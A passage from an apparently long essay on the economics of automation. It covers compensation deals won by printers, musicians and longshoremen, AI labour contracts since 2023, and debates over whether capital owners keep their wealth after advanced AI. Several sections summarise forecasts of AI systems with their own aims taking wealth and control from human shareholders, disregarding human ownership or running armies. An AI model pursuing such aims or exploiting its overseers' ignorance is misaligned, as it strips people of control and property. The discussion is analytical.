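The craftsmen can bargain only until the machine is running. Once the craftsmen give way, the employers do better by keeping the 15 than by paying it. Craftsmen who foresee this will resist the machine, even if the employers mean to pay. Economists call this a commitment problem. Payment in advance would avoid it, but employers earn most of the gain later. A law could promise yearly payments instead, but a new parliament can repeal it.

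*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, supports this reasoning. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to make binding commitments, even if those commitments shifted political power between players.

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) applies the commitment problem to rulers. A hypothetical ruler earns 10 a year from an old monopoly and 50 from taxing everybody else. A rival with better technology would destroy the monopoly, but the ruler could collect 15 a year in tax from the rival. A ruler certain to stay in power will let the rival in, because the ruler's total income would rise from 60 to 65.

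Now suppose that industry would bring unrest and cut the ruler's chance of staying in power from 90% to 50%. Blocking industry is then worth 0.9 × 50 + 10, or 55, to the ruler, while letting it in is worth only 0.5 × 65, or 32.5. The ruler will therefore spend up to 22.5 to keep it out. The people who would take over could offer the ruler a pension, but once in power they would have no reason to pay it.

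In 1850 Russia had only 501 km of railway and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km, while Germany had 5,856 km and Britain 9,797 km. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the difference to elites' fear of losing political power. Russian and Austrian elites feared that industry would bring revolution, but British and German landowners expected to keep their power and did not try to stop it. German landowners later used that power to obtain tariffs on imported food, so they got compensation without relying on anyone's promise. Russia changed its policy after losing the Crimean War.

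The comparison covers four countries, and Acemoglu and Robinson describe their account of the differences as speculative. Russia was also poorer and more thinly populated than Britain, which would have delayed its railways anyway. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* narrows the claim with a later model, in which rulers block development when they face little political competition but still have reason to fear losing power. Rulers who are firmly entrenched or have many competitors are unlikely to block it.

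Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that groups that would lose only money rarely block a technology. Weak groups can't block it, and powerful ones would rather tax its profits. The guild bans on the ribbon loom don't fit this well, since the masters were protecting their incomes. But guilds outside Basel could not tax the profits that looms earned there.

### Voting against a gain

A group may also reject a change that would benefit most of its members, because they can't tell in advance who will lose. Fernandez and Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that this can happen even if everyone is rational and nobody minds taking risks.

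Suppose 100 workers vote on a new machine, and 40 of them know that they will gain 5 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 5 and 40 will lose 4, but none of them knows which. Each of the 60 therefore expects:

(20 × 5 − 40 × 4) ÷ 60 = −1

All 60 vote no. The machine would have benefited 60 people and added 140 in total, but it loses by 60 votes to 40.

Uncertainty can also lead people to accept a change that will hurt most of them, but they then find out how it affects them and can reverse it. If they reject a change, they learn nothing about who would have gained, so the next vote will probably go the same way. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this kind of uncertainty favours leaving things as they are.

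The main evidence for the theory comes from trade reform. Authoritarian governments opened up the economies of Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, against the wishes of business. Business later became the strongest defender of the new policies. This fits the theory, although the firms that the reforms had ruined no longer existed to oppose them.

Compensation could solve the problem in principle. If each of the 60 winners paid 3, each of the 40 losers could receive 4.5. Each winner would then be ahead by 2 and each loser by 0.5, so all 100 should vote yes. But once the machine arrives, the winners know who they are, and their majority could vote to stop the payments, saving each of them 3. Workers who expect this will still vote no at the start.

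### Why large groups struggle to bargain

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Suppose 10,000 workers seek compensation through a campaign that wins $10 for every $1 spent, split equally among them. A worker who contributes $1 gets back a tenth of a cent from it, so he does better to keep his money and collect his share of whatever the others win. If five employers ran a campaign with the same return, each would get back $2 for every $1 it spent, so any one of them would gain even by paying for the campaign alone.

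The Luddites may have failed to secure compensation partly because few workers joined them. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, the active Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, at a time when textiles employed as many as a million people. Fear also kept people away, because Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence. Far more people signed the weavers' petition for a minimum wage, but signing involved almost no effort or risk, and employers lost nothing by ignoring it.

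Olson thought that large groups succeed mainly when they can force members to contribute or offer them something outsiders don't get. A union that controls hiring can do both, because a worker who leaves the union loses access to the work.

Free riding affects the winners too. Millions of people who saved a few pence on a shirt would not have organised to compensate weavers, even if most of them had thought it fair. The groups that did secure compensation got it from a small number of employers.

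### American printers and the Linotype

In 1887, American printers still set type by hand, much as printers had in the sixteenth century. The Linotype, a keyboard-operated machine that cast whole lines of type in metal, let one operator do the work of about four hand compositors. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, estimates that the 7,500 Linotypes in the United States and Canada by 1904 could have replaced 36,000 hand compositors.

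The International Typographical Union, the printers' union, decided early to accept typesetting machines and try to control who ran them. In 1888, when fewer than 100 were in use, it urged its local branches to recognise the machines and get union members hired to run them at a compositor's pay. A year later, it ruled that only trained printers could operate them. Branches agreed to lower pay for members who were still learning, and some bought or rented machines for them to practise on.

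By 1904, operators in the ten largest American cities earned about 20% more an hour than hand compositors had in 1891. Most worked eight hours a day instead of ten, so their daily pay was about the same. Newspapers gave in easily on hours because they needed most of their typesetters just before going to press.

The printers still got only a small part of what the machine saved. In one hour it did work that took four hours by hand, and its operator earned 1.2 times the old hourly wage. Of the three hours' wages saved, the operator received 0.2 of an hour's wage, or about 7%. The rest paid for the machines or went to owners and customers. A trade journal complained in 1896 that hardly one in ten of the printing firms with machines was making more profit than before, because they had passed the savings on to the public.

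Growing demand for printing contributed to the result, which many people credited entirely to the union's strength. In 15 New York offices, 293 machines initially cut the number of printers from 1,512 to 968. After 1897, cheaper typesetting led to so much more printing that the extra work outweighed the jobs lost to machines. Without that growth, the rule about trained printers would have protected far fewer people.

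The union protected some printers better than others. Older men who couldn't reach the required speed moved to small towns or left the trade. Apprentices, who learned faster, might have taken the operators' jobs, so from 1894 the union kept almost all of them off the machines, relaxing the rule only slightly in 1903. Printers also fared unevenly in Melbourne, where two newspapers dismissed over two-thirds of their typesetters. According to the Old Treasury Building, a museum in the city, Linotype operators at another paper were earning about three times the male basic wage by 1926, and the trade remained closed to women.

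The American printers' gains lasted until computers replaced the Linotype. In 1974, printers at New York's main newspapers gave up control over automation in exchange for guaranteed lifetime jobs for those already working there. With few new members joining, the national union merged into a larger one at the end of 1986.

### Musicians and the recording fund

By the early 1940s, musicians were making records that radio stations and bars could play, on the air or on a jukebox, instead of hiring a band. In August 1942 James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, ordered members to stop recording. Nearly all professional instrumentalists in the country belonged to the union, so record companies had to rely on recordings they had already made and on singers without a band.

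Decca settled in September 1943, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. The companies agreed to pay the union between a quarter of a cent and five cents for most records they sold, depending on the record's price. This was about 1% of the price of an ordinary record, so a 50-cent hit that sold a million copies brought in about $5,000. The union spent the money on free public concerts, which gave work to members who had never made a record.

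The musicians had won a claim on the technology itself, so their income from it grew with record sales. But in 1947 Congress outlawed payments to funds that a union ran alone. After a second recording ban in 1948, the companies and the union set up a new fund under an independent trustee. The fund still pays for concerts.

The musicians who made the records resented the fund because they thought the payments should have gone to them. In 1958, many of those in Los Angeles left to form a rival union. Later contracts gave recording musicians part of the money. The concerts were a modest replacement for steady jobs in theatres and radio orchestras, which did not come back.

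### Longshoremen on the Pacific coast

Dockworkers on the American West Coast had accumulated rules that made loading a ship slow and expensive. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1966), many sling loads could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Each hatch had eight men, four working while four rested. Cargo that arrived on one pallet had to go onto the dock and then onto another pallet before it went aboard. Employers couldn't change these rules without the agreement of the dockworkers' union, which had closed the ports several times.

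In 1957 the union decided to let employers buy out the rules. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), trucks and railways were taking cargo from ships, and the union feared government intervention if it refused to change.

Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million they had already paid, for a total of $29 million. In return, they could introduce machines, use smaller gangs and stop handling cargo twice. The money was for early retirement, death and disability benefits, and a guaranteed minimum income if machines reduced the work. The guarantee was later set at 35 hours' pay a week. A man who retired early could receive $7,920, about a year and a half of guaranteed pay.

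Paying by instalments eased the commitment problem for both sides. Employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day if the men stopped work in breach of the agreement. If the payments had stopped, the union could have gone on strike while the employers still needed its members.

Employers gained an estimated net $120 million over the period, according to Keesling. Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, puts the saving at about $200 million. If Keesling's figure is what was left after employers paid into the fund, the longshoremen got between 15% and 20% of the gain, not counting wage rises.

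The longshoremen never needed the income guarantee, because trade was growing. By 1966 the guarantee had left a surplus of $13 million, and 8,726 longshoremen received $1,223 each from the fund, which also covered clerks. A new five-year agreement dropped the guarantee, raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and provided another $34.5 million.

Keesling's figures show what happened next:

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
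|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 23.8 million | 26.7 million | 12.0 million |
| Cargo handled, in weighted tons | 19.9 million | 31.2 million | 56.5 million |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $15.53 |
| Total labour cost | $98 million | $157 million | $187 million |

American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1960 and 1977. After adjusting for inflation, employers paid over 80% more for an hour of longshore work but slightly less for longshore work in total, even though the ports handled almost three times as much cargo. The longshoremen who remained did very well, but longshoremen as a group only maintained about the same total income, and their share of wealth fell.

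The 1960 fund covered only "present fully registered" men, and the union expected their number to fall as they retired. More than a third of younger workers voted against the deal, according to Carlsson. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a longshoreman, said his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited. Carlsson blames the agreement for the loss of San Francisco's port and thousands of jobs. That seems too harsh, since Oakland had more space for containers and better road and rail links, and shippers would have wanted containers whatever the union did.

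By 1971 the union was weaker because other workers were packing containers away from the docks. It struck for 134 days. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1974 *Wage Chronology* reports that the union won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men, 18 hours for a second class of workers, and a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed or unpacked near the ports. The tax would have given longshoremen a claim on the new technology, like the one the musicians had. Freight companies complained, and a federal judge ruled the tax illegal in May 1972, three months after the agreement.

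### Agreements on AI and automation since 2023

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, who belong to a different union, have tried to keep fully automated equipment out. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they won a six-year contract, expiring in 2030, that bans such equipment and raises pay by about 62%. Employers can still introduce some partly automated machinery if they protect or add jobs.

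American film and television actors won the right in 2023 to consent to digital copies of themselves and be paid for them. After a strike of almost 11 months, video-game performers won similar terms in July 2025, along with an immediate pay rise of about 15%. They can also suspend their consent during a strike, which stops companies from using their digital copies to make new material.

Other unions have won notice periods or severance pay. Journalists at Politico have a contract that requires 60 days' notice before the company introduces AI that affects their jobs, and in late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract's AI rules. In 2023, many Las Vegas casino workers won severance of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their job. Someone with ten years' service would get a single payment of $20,000.

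These terms are worth having, but none of them gives workers a stake in the companies that make AI. The actors' protection may also lose value, because a studio needs an actor's consent to copy that actor but may not need anyone's if it can invent a convincing performer. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, so most people whose work AI might take over have no such contract. Transformer points out that the lawyers, doctors and other professionals who now feel threatened are more numerous and politically influential than skilled textile workers were. They may do better by lobbying for legal protection than by bargaining with employers.

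### What the buyers were paying for

Printers, musicians and longshoremen won compensation because they could make a change slower or more expensive for the companies that wanted it. How much they stood to lose mattered much less. If a machine saves an employer $100 a year and workers can delay it by three years, their consent is worth up to $300 to the employer, whether they will lose $200 or $2,000. It is worth nothing if they can't delay the machine. The Pacific employers' $29 million was roughly one year's savings, so the deal made sense for them if they thought the union could delay the change for more than a year. The hand-loom weavers lost far more than the longshoremen, but mill owners could run power looms without them.

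An early warning is unusually valuable to a group whose consent employers need. An investor has to know which companies will succeed and when, but a union selling its consent gets paid whichever company wins. It mainly needs to learn that change is coming while employers still depend on its members. The printers set their policy when there were fewer than 100 machines, and the longshoremen sold their work rules before containers had moved much of the work off the docks.

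Growing demand made the bargains cheaper to keep. In 1960, employers could promise not to dismiss longshoremen partly because there would be more work for them in 1966. A union facing a technology that replaced its members much faster than demand grew would have had to ask for far more money or accept that many would lose their jobs.

Existing members negotiated these agreements and voted on them. The people who would have become printers or longshoremen twenty years later had no vote, and employers had no reason to pay them. A promise of a job for life ends when the worker retires, and a retirement payment lasts only until the family spends it. The musicians' fund has lasted much longer because it draws on sales rather than protecting a fixed list of people. Supporters of public wealth funds want something similar for whole populations, including people not yet born.

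## Would today's owners of capital keep their share after advanced AI?

Printers and longshoremen could sell their consent only while employers needed them. Owners of capital are in a stronger position because they have a claim on what machines produce whether or not anyone needs their work. Some people expect that after advanced AI, human owners will still dwindle to a small part of a much richer economy, as the landed aristocracy did. Others expect whoever is rich when AI replaces human work to stay rich permanently.

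These forecasts are partly about different divisions of wealth, one between people and AI systems and the other between rich people and everyone else. A few families could end up with nearly all human wealth while human wealth became a small part of the total.

### Humans as the next aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects humans' share of wealth to shrink even if the change is peaceful and they own all the capital when AI takes over most work. The aristocracy's share shrank even though it also started with most of the capital and controlled the government.

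Today's owners of capital could lose their share because a technological revolution creates new kinds of capital. Industrialists started with far less wealth than landowners, but factories could multiply in a way that farmland could not. After advanced AI, the fastest-growing assets might be computing power, AI systems or things nobody has thought of yet, and the owners of most of today's assets might own little of them.

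Millidge argues that even investors who diversify widely may not keep their share of wealth, because no fund holds every start-up and most growth in periods of technological transformation comes from new firms. Some of these firms hardly need outside investors. An early manufacturer could use the profits from one mill to build the next, and the founders of successful websites often sold only a small part of their companies. This has been less true of AI companies so far, because they have needed enormous sums for data centres.

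Owners could also fail to collect everything their capital earns. Suppose three AI businesses would pay up to 10, 20 and 30 to use the same kind of site. An owner who has to charge them all the same price earns the most by charging 20, which two of them will pay, for a total of 40. The business that would have paid 30 keeps 10, which it can invest. To prevent this, the owner would need to know how much each business would pay. Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close to collecting everything, because they knew roughly what a field would yield and their tenants had few alternatives. Landlords knew much less about what a factory on the same field would earn.

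Finally, shareholders have limited control over the companies they own. Someone with shares in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them, while its managers work on it full time. AI managers that were faster and more capable than their shareholders would widen this gap, and human ownership might become a formality long before the human share of wealth looked small.

Millidge thinks people might live better than today's billionaires even as their share of wealth approached zero. His argument also depends on AI systems having their own aims and being able to keep what they earn. If every AI manager wanted only to enrich its human shareholders, it would have no reason to take advantage of knowing more than they did. Millidge therefore wants to prevent people from creating AI systems that can pursue long-term goals, copy themselves and support themselves without human control.

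### How quickly a leak dilutes the owners

Millidge also claims that if owners lose even 1% of new value to newcomers, who then invest it, the owners' share will shrink geometrically. The math is correct, but at 1% the share would shrink extremely slowly.

Start with owners who hold everything, worth 100. The economy doubles to 200, and 1% of the growth on their holdings goes to newcomers. The owners now have 199, or 99.5%. In the next doubling their 199 grows by another 199, of which they lose 1.99, while the newcomers keep all the growth on their own 1. The owners have about 396 out of 400, or 99%. In general:

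owners' share = starting share × (1 − leak ÷ 2)^(number of doublings)

| Part of their growth that owners lose | Share after 10 doublings | Share after 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 61% |
| 10% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 20% | almost nothing |
| 50% | 6% | almost nothing |

Ten doublings make an economy about a thousand times as large, and take about 234 years at 3% annual growth or 26 years at 30%. Growth would probably reach physical limits before a hundred doublings, which would multiply the economy by about 10^30. Human owners therefore have little to worry about from a 1% leak, but with a 30% leak and fast growth they would lose most of their share within a human lifetime.

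The result also depends on who receives the growth on newcomers' wealth. If the original owners captured 99% of all new wealth, including the growth on what newcomers already had, their share would fall to 99% and stay there, because newcomers would own 1% of the wealth and receive 1% of the growth. A tax on newcomers' wealth could have this effect.

Millidge thinks established owners capture less than half of new value, which would make the leak more than 50%. American history partly supports this. If an economy grows 3% a year and dividends on existing shares grow two percentage points more slowly, as they roughly did in the twentieth century, about two-thirds of the growth goes elsewhere. As explained earlier, that overstates the loss. More importantly, the newcomers in that period were people, so none of the leak reduced the human share.

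Spending also dilutes existing owners' share once newcomers own something. If people own 90% of the economy and consume half their returns, while AI owners hold the other 10% and reinvest everything, spending alone will cut people's share to about a quarter by the time the AI owners' wealth has doubled ten times.

### The case for permanent fortunes

Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, made the opposite forecast in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means much the same as advanced AI. His argument starts from the fact that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started his rocket company, Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later with much less money and overtook it. Rich people often can't tell who is talented, and talented people may not want to work for them.

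AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone who could pay for the computers could run as many copies of the best AI researcher as they liked. Investors would no longer need brilliant founders or have to give them large stakes. People without capital would lose their main way of overtaking people who had it.

Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion from the argument outlined at the start, that capital has earned less as it accumulated because machines need workers. They compare capital to wells in a desert. Each new well makes its owner richer but lowers the price of water. If everybody keeps digging, the price can fall so far that well owners as a group earn less than before. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital has not been a good enough substitute for labour to prevent this, at least in the United States.

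If robots could build and run other robots, a shortage of workers would not limit their use. Adding more robots would then lower the return on capital much less than adding machines that need people to run them, so total income from capital could keep growing faster than wages.

Trammell and Patel measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares and the poorer half own 1%. Poorer families who own anything often own a cheap house, which would be of little use to an automated economy.

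If everyone saved the same fraction of their income after advanced AI, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at a very high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising instead, because rich people tend to save more and can get better returns.

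If returns were high, small differences in saving would lead to large differences in wealth. At a return of 20% a year, a family that reinvests 90% of its income grows 18% richer each year, and one that reinvests 70% grows 14% richer. If they start equal, the first family will be 5.6 times as rich as the second after 50 years. Today the second family's children could catch up by working, but in this economy they could not.

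Trammell and Patel's assumption about returns relies on rich people being able to buy investments that others can't. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. This advantage for the rich may not last, since AI could make it easier to value private companies or to pool small savings.

Trammell and Patel disagree with Millidge most about founders. New founders have regularly taken some of the growth that would otherwise have gone to old fortunes. Trammell and Patel think this will stop when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", because an AI that invents a product would own no part of it. Millidge expects AI systems to become the new founders, and the founders' share of growth would then go to AIs instead of people.

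### What other economists dispute

Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. That would require either that people be worse than machines at everything, with no comparative advantage left, or that capital keep accumulating without limit. Investors will keep buying more machines only while new ones earn enough to cover their loss in value and reward investors for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, machines must earn 33% a year, no matter how many already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

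This hurdle is probably lower than it looks, because the progress that makes a chip obsolete also makes its replacement cheaper or better. But Albrecht is right that wages could fall as a share of income for a long time and still matter to most people.

Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that labour's share of income approaches zero. People may still do some jobs, and their wages settle at the cost of running computers that could do the same work. If that cost is $30,000 a year, the worker earns about $30,000 even if the economy becomes a hundred times larger. If workers initially received 60% of income and the economy grew a hundredfold while total wages stayed the same, their share would fall to 0.6%.

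Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a steep tax on capital. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax and the government takes half, capital has to earn 10% before tax. People will build fewer machines until the remaining ones earn that much, and workers with fewer machines to use will be less productive and earn less. An international agreement could stop owners from moving their capital abroad but could not make them save.

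His argument applies best to the years when most people still live on wages. Once wages are negligible, a capital tax has little effect on them, and its main drawback is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. They also discuss taxing consumption, which would do less to discourage saving but would leave ownership concentrated.

The main reply in *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) is that early ownership need not determine who owns things later. Karl Marx saw real pressures towards concentrated wealth in the nineteenth century but failed to foresee how markets and democracies would respond. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had huge leads, but neither dominates its industry today. Owners who hoard a resource also encourage other people to invent substitutes.

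The company examples are only a partial answer to the forecast. Shareholders can sell out of a fading company and buy into its successors, so a company's decline does not show that its owners lost their share of wealth. Companies also lost their lead partly because people with little capital could start better ones, and Laine expects that opportunity to end. Democratic redistribution is the stronger part of the reply, provided voters keep control of the government.

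Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, thinks most of this debate leaves out the important questions. His essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) criticises economists for assuming that property rights will stay secure and that only people will own and consume things. He calculates that a forecast resting on ten such assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, has only a 0.6% chance of holding. That treats the assumptions as unrelated and supposes that any one failure would overturn the forecast, and neither is quite true here. For instance, if AI systems came to own half of all wealth, the human half could still become as unequal as Trammell and Patel expect.

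Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more specific version of the objection in *Dos Capital* (2026). He agrees that the conclusion about inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions. But he thinks that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it because they will be the best investors. If they aren't allowed to, he doubts that such capable systems could do business easily or that they would keep respecting human ownership.

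### Why fortunes might not last

Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) gives eight reasons why Laine's frozen distribution might not come about. Some involve outcomes much worse than inequality, such as AI killing everyone. Alexander thinks taxation is the most likely peaceful way to prevent it. Voters may tolerate great fortunes while they think rewarding business makes everyone richer, but they may be less generous to immortal billionaires who no longer do anything.

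A tax could reduce large fortunes' share of wealth even while those fortunes kept growing. If the economy grows 20% a year and taxes hold the growth of large fortunes to 15%, their share will halve about every 16 years. Laine is less hopeful, because he accepts the historical argument that only wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues have greatly reduced inequality. Waldenström's work on the twentieth century points to a gentler cause, which is that ordinary people bought houses and built up pensions. But most of them paid for these out of wages, so this could not happen again after advanced AI unless governments gave people capital or an income they could save.

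Large families could also break up fortunes through inheritance. A fortune divided among four children in every generation soon becomes many small ones. Alexander doubts this would be enough, since some families would have few heirs and keep their fortunes together.

He also points out that when people are born might matter more than today's class differences. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and, for a brief period, investments grow a thousandfold annually. Someone who invests half of the first payment will have $25 million a year later, while a person born after this period starts with $50,000. People alive today, including those with modest savings, could become an aristocracy over everyone born later. Such returns are unrealistic, but lower returns would produce the same effect more slowly.

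In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander argues that people who fear being left behind should worry less. He regards a world where a few rich people capture everything as a narrow possibility between extinction and plenty for all, and jokes that the poorest people in that world might each own a moon. This is reassuring about how wealthy people would be in absolute terms, but only if the few owners are generous or can be made to share.

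### If nobody needs your work

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that anybody could keep their share. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people produce something useful and can threaten those in power. A government that lives on income tax gains from schools, roads and fair courts because these help citizens earn more. If it could live on taxes from AI companies instead, educating people would bring in no revenue.

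They compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed. Rulers funded by oil need only enough workers to extract it. AI could have a stronger effect, since oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and oil eventually runs out.

But oil states differ widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both had been poor countries under long-lasting autocrats. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

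So a government that doesn't depend on its people's work may still provide for them. Eibl and Hertog think rulers set welfare spending according to what threatens their hold on power. This supports Drago and Laine's second reason more than their first. It also means it matters whether people could still threaten a government that had AI soldiers and police.

Critics in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* also object that countries such as Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what resources do. They add that economic pressure works slowly, so people are more likely to lose control through a coup or propaganda. Drago and Laine's side answers that coups become easier when nobody needs the population's work. That seems right, and it means that economic pressure matters mainly through its effect on political power.

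*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar danger but presents it as an unlikely extreme. Even the most powerful people have always needed workers and soldiers. If robots ended this dependence, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no self-interested reason to support a basic income. Carvalho also thinks AI companies could threaten whole countries by cutting off services, much as a national strike does. The closest precedent he sees is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism. A milder one is the fate of Japan's samurai, highly trained swordsmen who were no match for conscripts with modern rifles.

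Owners of capital could also lose their share. As Kulveit points out, much property amounts to an entry in a database that a state or company maintains, and it has value only because the state will enforce the owner's claim. A shareholder who contributes no work, controls no AI and commands no soldiers depends on other people to honour that entry.

Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because they can cause destruction, as well as because they are useful. If many people could do great damage, governments would have to take them seriously. Kulveit replies in a comment on their essay that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten machines, and would give a government good reason to see its population as a danger. His reply is convincing, and few people would want to live in a society that relied on such threats anyway.

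Laws and voting rights offer better protection, though not a guarantee. Retired people produce little that governments can tax, but democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because other voters expect to grow old. Elections might no longer decide anything, however, if AI ran the army and the civil service. Alexander suggests checking early whether AI systems have instructions to obey their company or the elected government when the two conflict. Rules about whom AI must obey would be easier to obtain while governments and companies still need people's cooperation.

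### Where the comparison with the gentry works

A group can lose most of its share of wealth without losing a war or going bankrupt, as British landowners did. Farmland fell from two-thirds of British wealth to less than a quarter, even though landowners ran Parliament for most of the period. Starting with most of the country's wealth did not protect their share once most wealth was new.

Many aristocratic families stayed rich well into the twentieth century, so they did much better than Millidge's description of the aristocracy as irrelevant might suggest. This fits his prediction that people could live well after losing their dominance.

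The comparison is weaker when it comes to the assets today's owners hold. A family under a strict settlement often could not sell its farmland, whereas most investors can sell their shares within minutes, and many already own part of the companies building AI. They are closer to landowners with coal under their fields than to those who had only wheat. Trammell and Patel advise people who want lasting fortunes to restrict what their heirs can do with the wealth, as strict settlement did, but this would work only if the trustees could change what the family owned.

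A Victorian industrialist could own a factory, sign contracts, leave money to his children and eventually sit in Parliament. AI systems can do none of this in their own name today, which makes the law on AI ownership the most important difference between the two cases. Keeping that law unchanged would block the most direct way for wealth to pass from today's owners to AI systems, though an AI that managed a company could still control its money in practice. Goldstein and Salib expect that AIs will have to be brought into the economic and political order. Giving AIs the right to keep what they earn could help people and AI systems live together peacefully, but it would also create the new class of owners that Millidge describes.

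Change could also be much faster. British wealth multiplied by 2.3 between 1870 and 1910, which gave families forty years to notice and adjust. An economy that doubled every year would grow that much in about 14 months. Parliament took longer than 14 months to make settled land easier to sell, and owners who waited for a similar reform would miss most of the growth.

Landowners wrote the laws that protected them and gave up that power gradually, to voters who were mostly workers. Today's large shareholders have influence, but they already share control of lawmaking with voters who own little stock. If democracy survives, these voters will have good reason to tax capital, and the largest owners may lose some of their share of wealth to other people before they lose any to machines. If democracy doesn't survive, whoever controls the AI will decide how secure property is.

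The gentry also understood the economy about as well as the people who overtook them. Human owners might understand it much less well than AI does, and Kulveit compares them to a five-year-old among adults. But children can own a great deal. The last of the three Sutton heirs inherited his family's estates as a baby. Other people must have managed the property while he was a child, and he kept it because the law required them to run it for his benefit.

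## What people can hold before advanced AI, and who can obtain it

Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population holds about half of what it owns in real estate, usually their own homes.

If AI reduces what people earn from work, they will need some other claim on what the economy produces. This claim could be a share in a company, a piece of land, a licence or a legal right to money from the government.

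### Who owns the leading AI developers

Trammell and Patel used xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an example of a business that ordinary savers could not invest in directly. That changed in 2026, when xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

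OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By September its chief executive thought the timing "ill-advised", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported the delay.

| Developer | Can the public buy shares? | Main known owners |
|---|---|---|
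| Google | Yes, through its parent company, Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders |
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 | SpaceX's shareholders, including Musk |
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7%, seven founders about 13% |
| OpenAI | No | Microsoft 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26%, before new investment in 2026 |

The percentages for Amazon and Google are projections from Anthropic's filing, summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The founders' figure is calculated from *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which valued their shares at about $142 billion when the company was worth around $1.1 trillion.

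The ownership figures for OpenAI come from *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) and are probably out of date. In February the company announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia, valuing it at $730 billion before the investment (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its 27% stake would have fallen to between 23% and 24%.

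Anthropic's founders and staff held about $433 billion at the end of the first day's trading. That was more than the poorest third of Americans own, according to an analysis quoted in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026). Their holdings fell to about $350 billion within days as the share price dropped.

Small investors got much less. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of the offered shares for them, as Revell reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). That is about $16 billion at most, or 1.5% of the company.

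An ordinary share in Anthropic gives its holder a claim on the company's profits but very little influence over what it does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board.

### Listed shares

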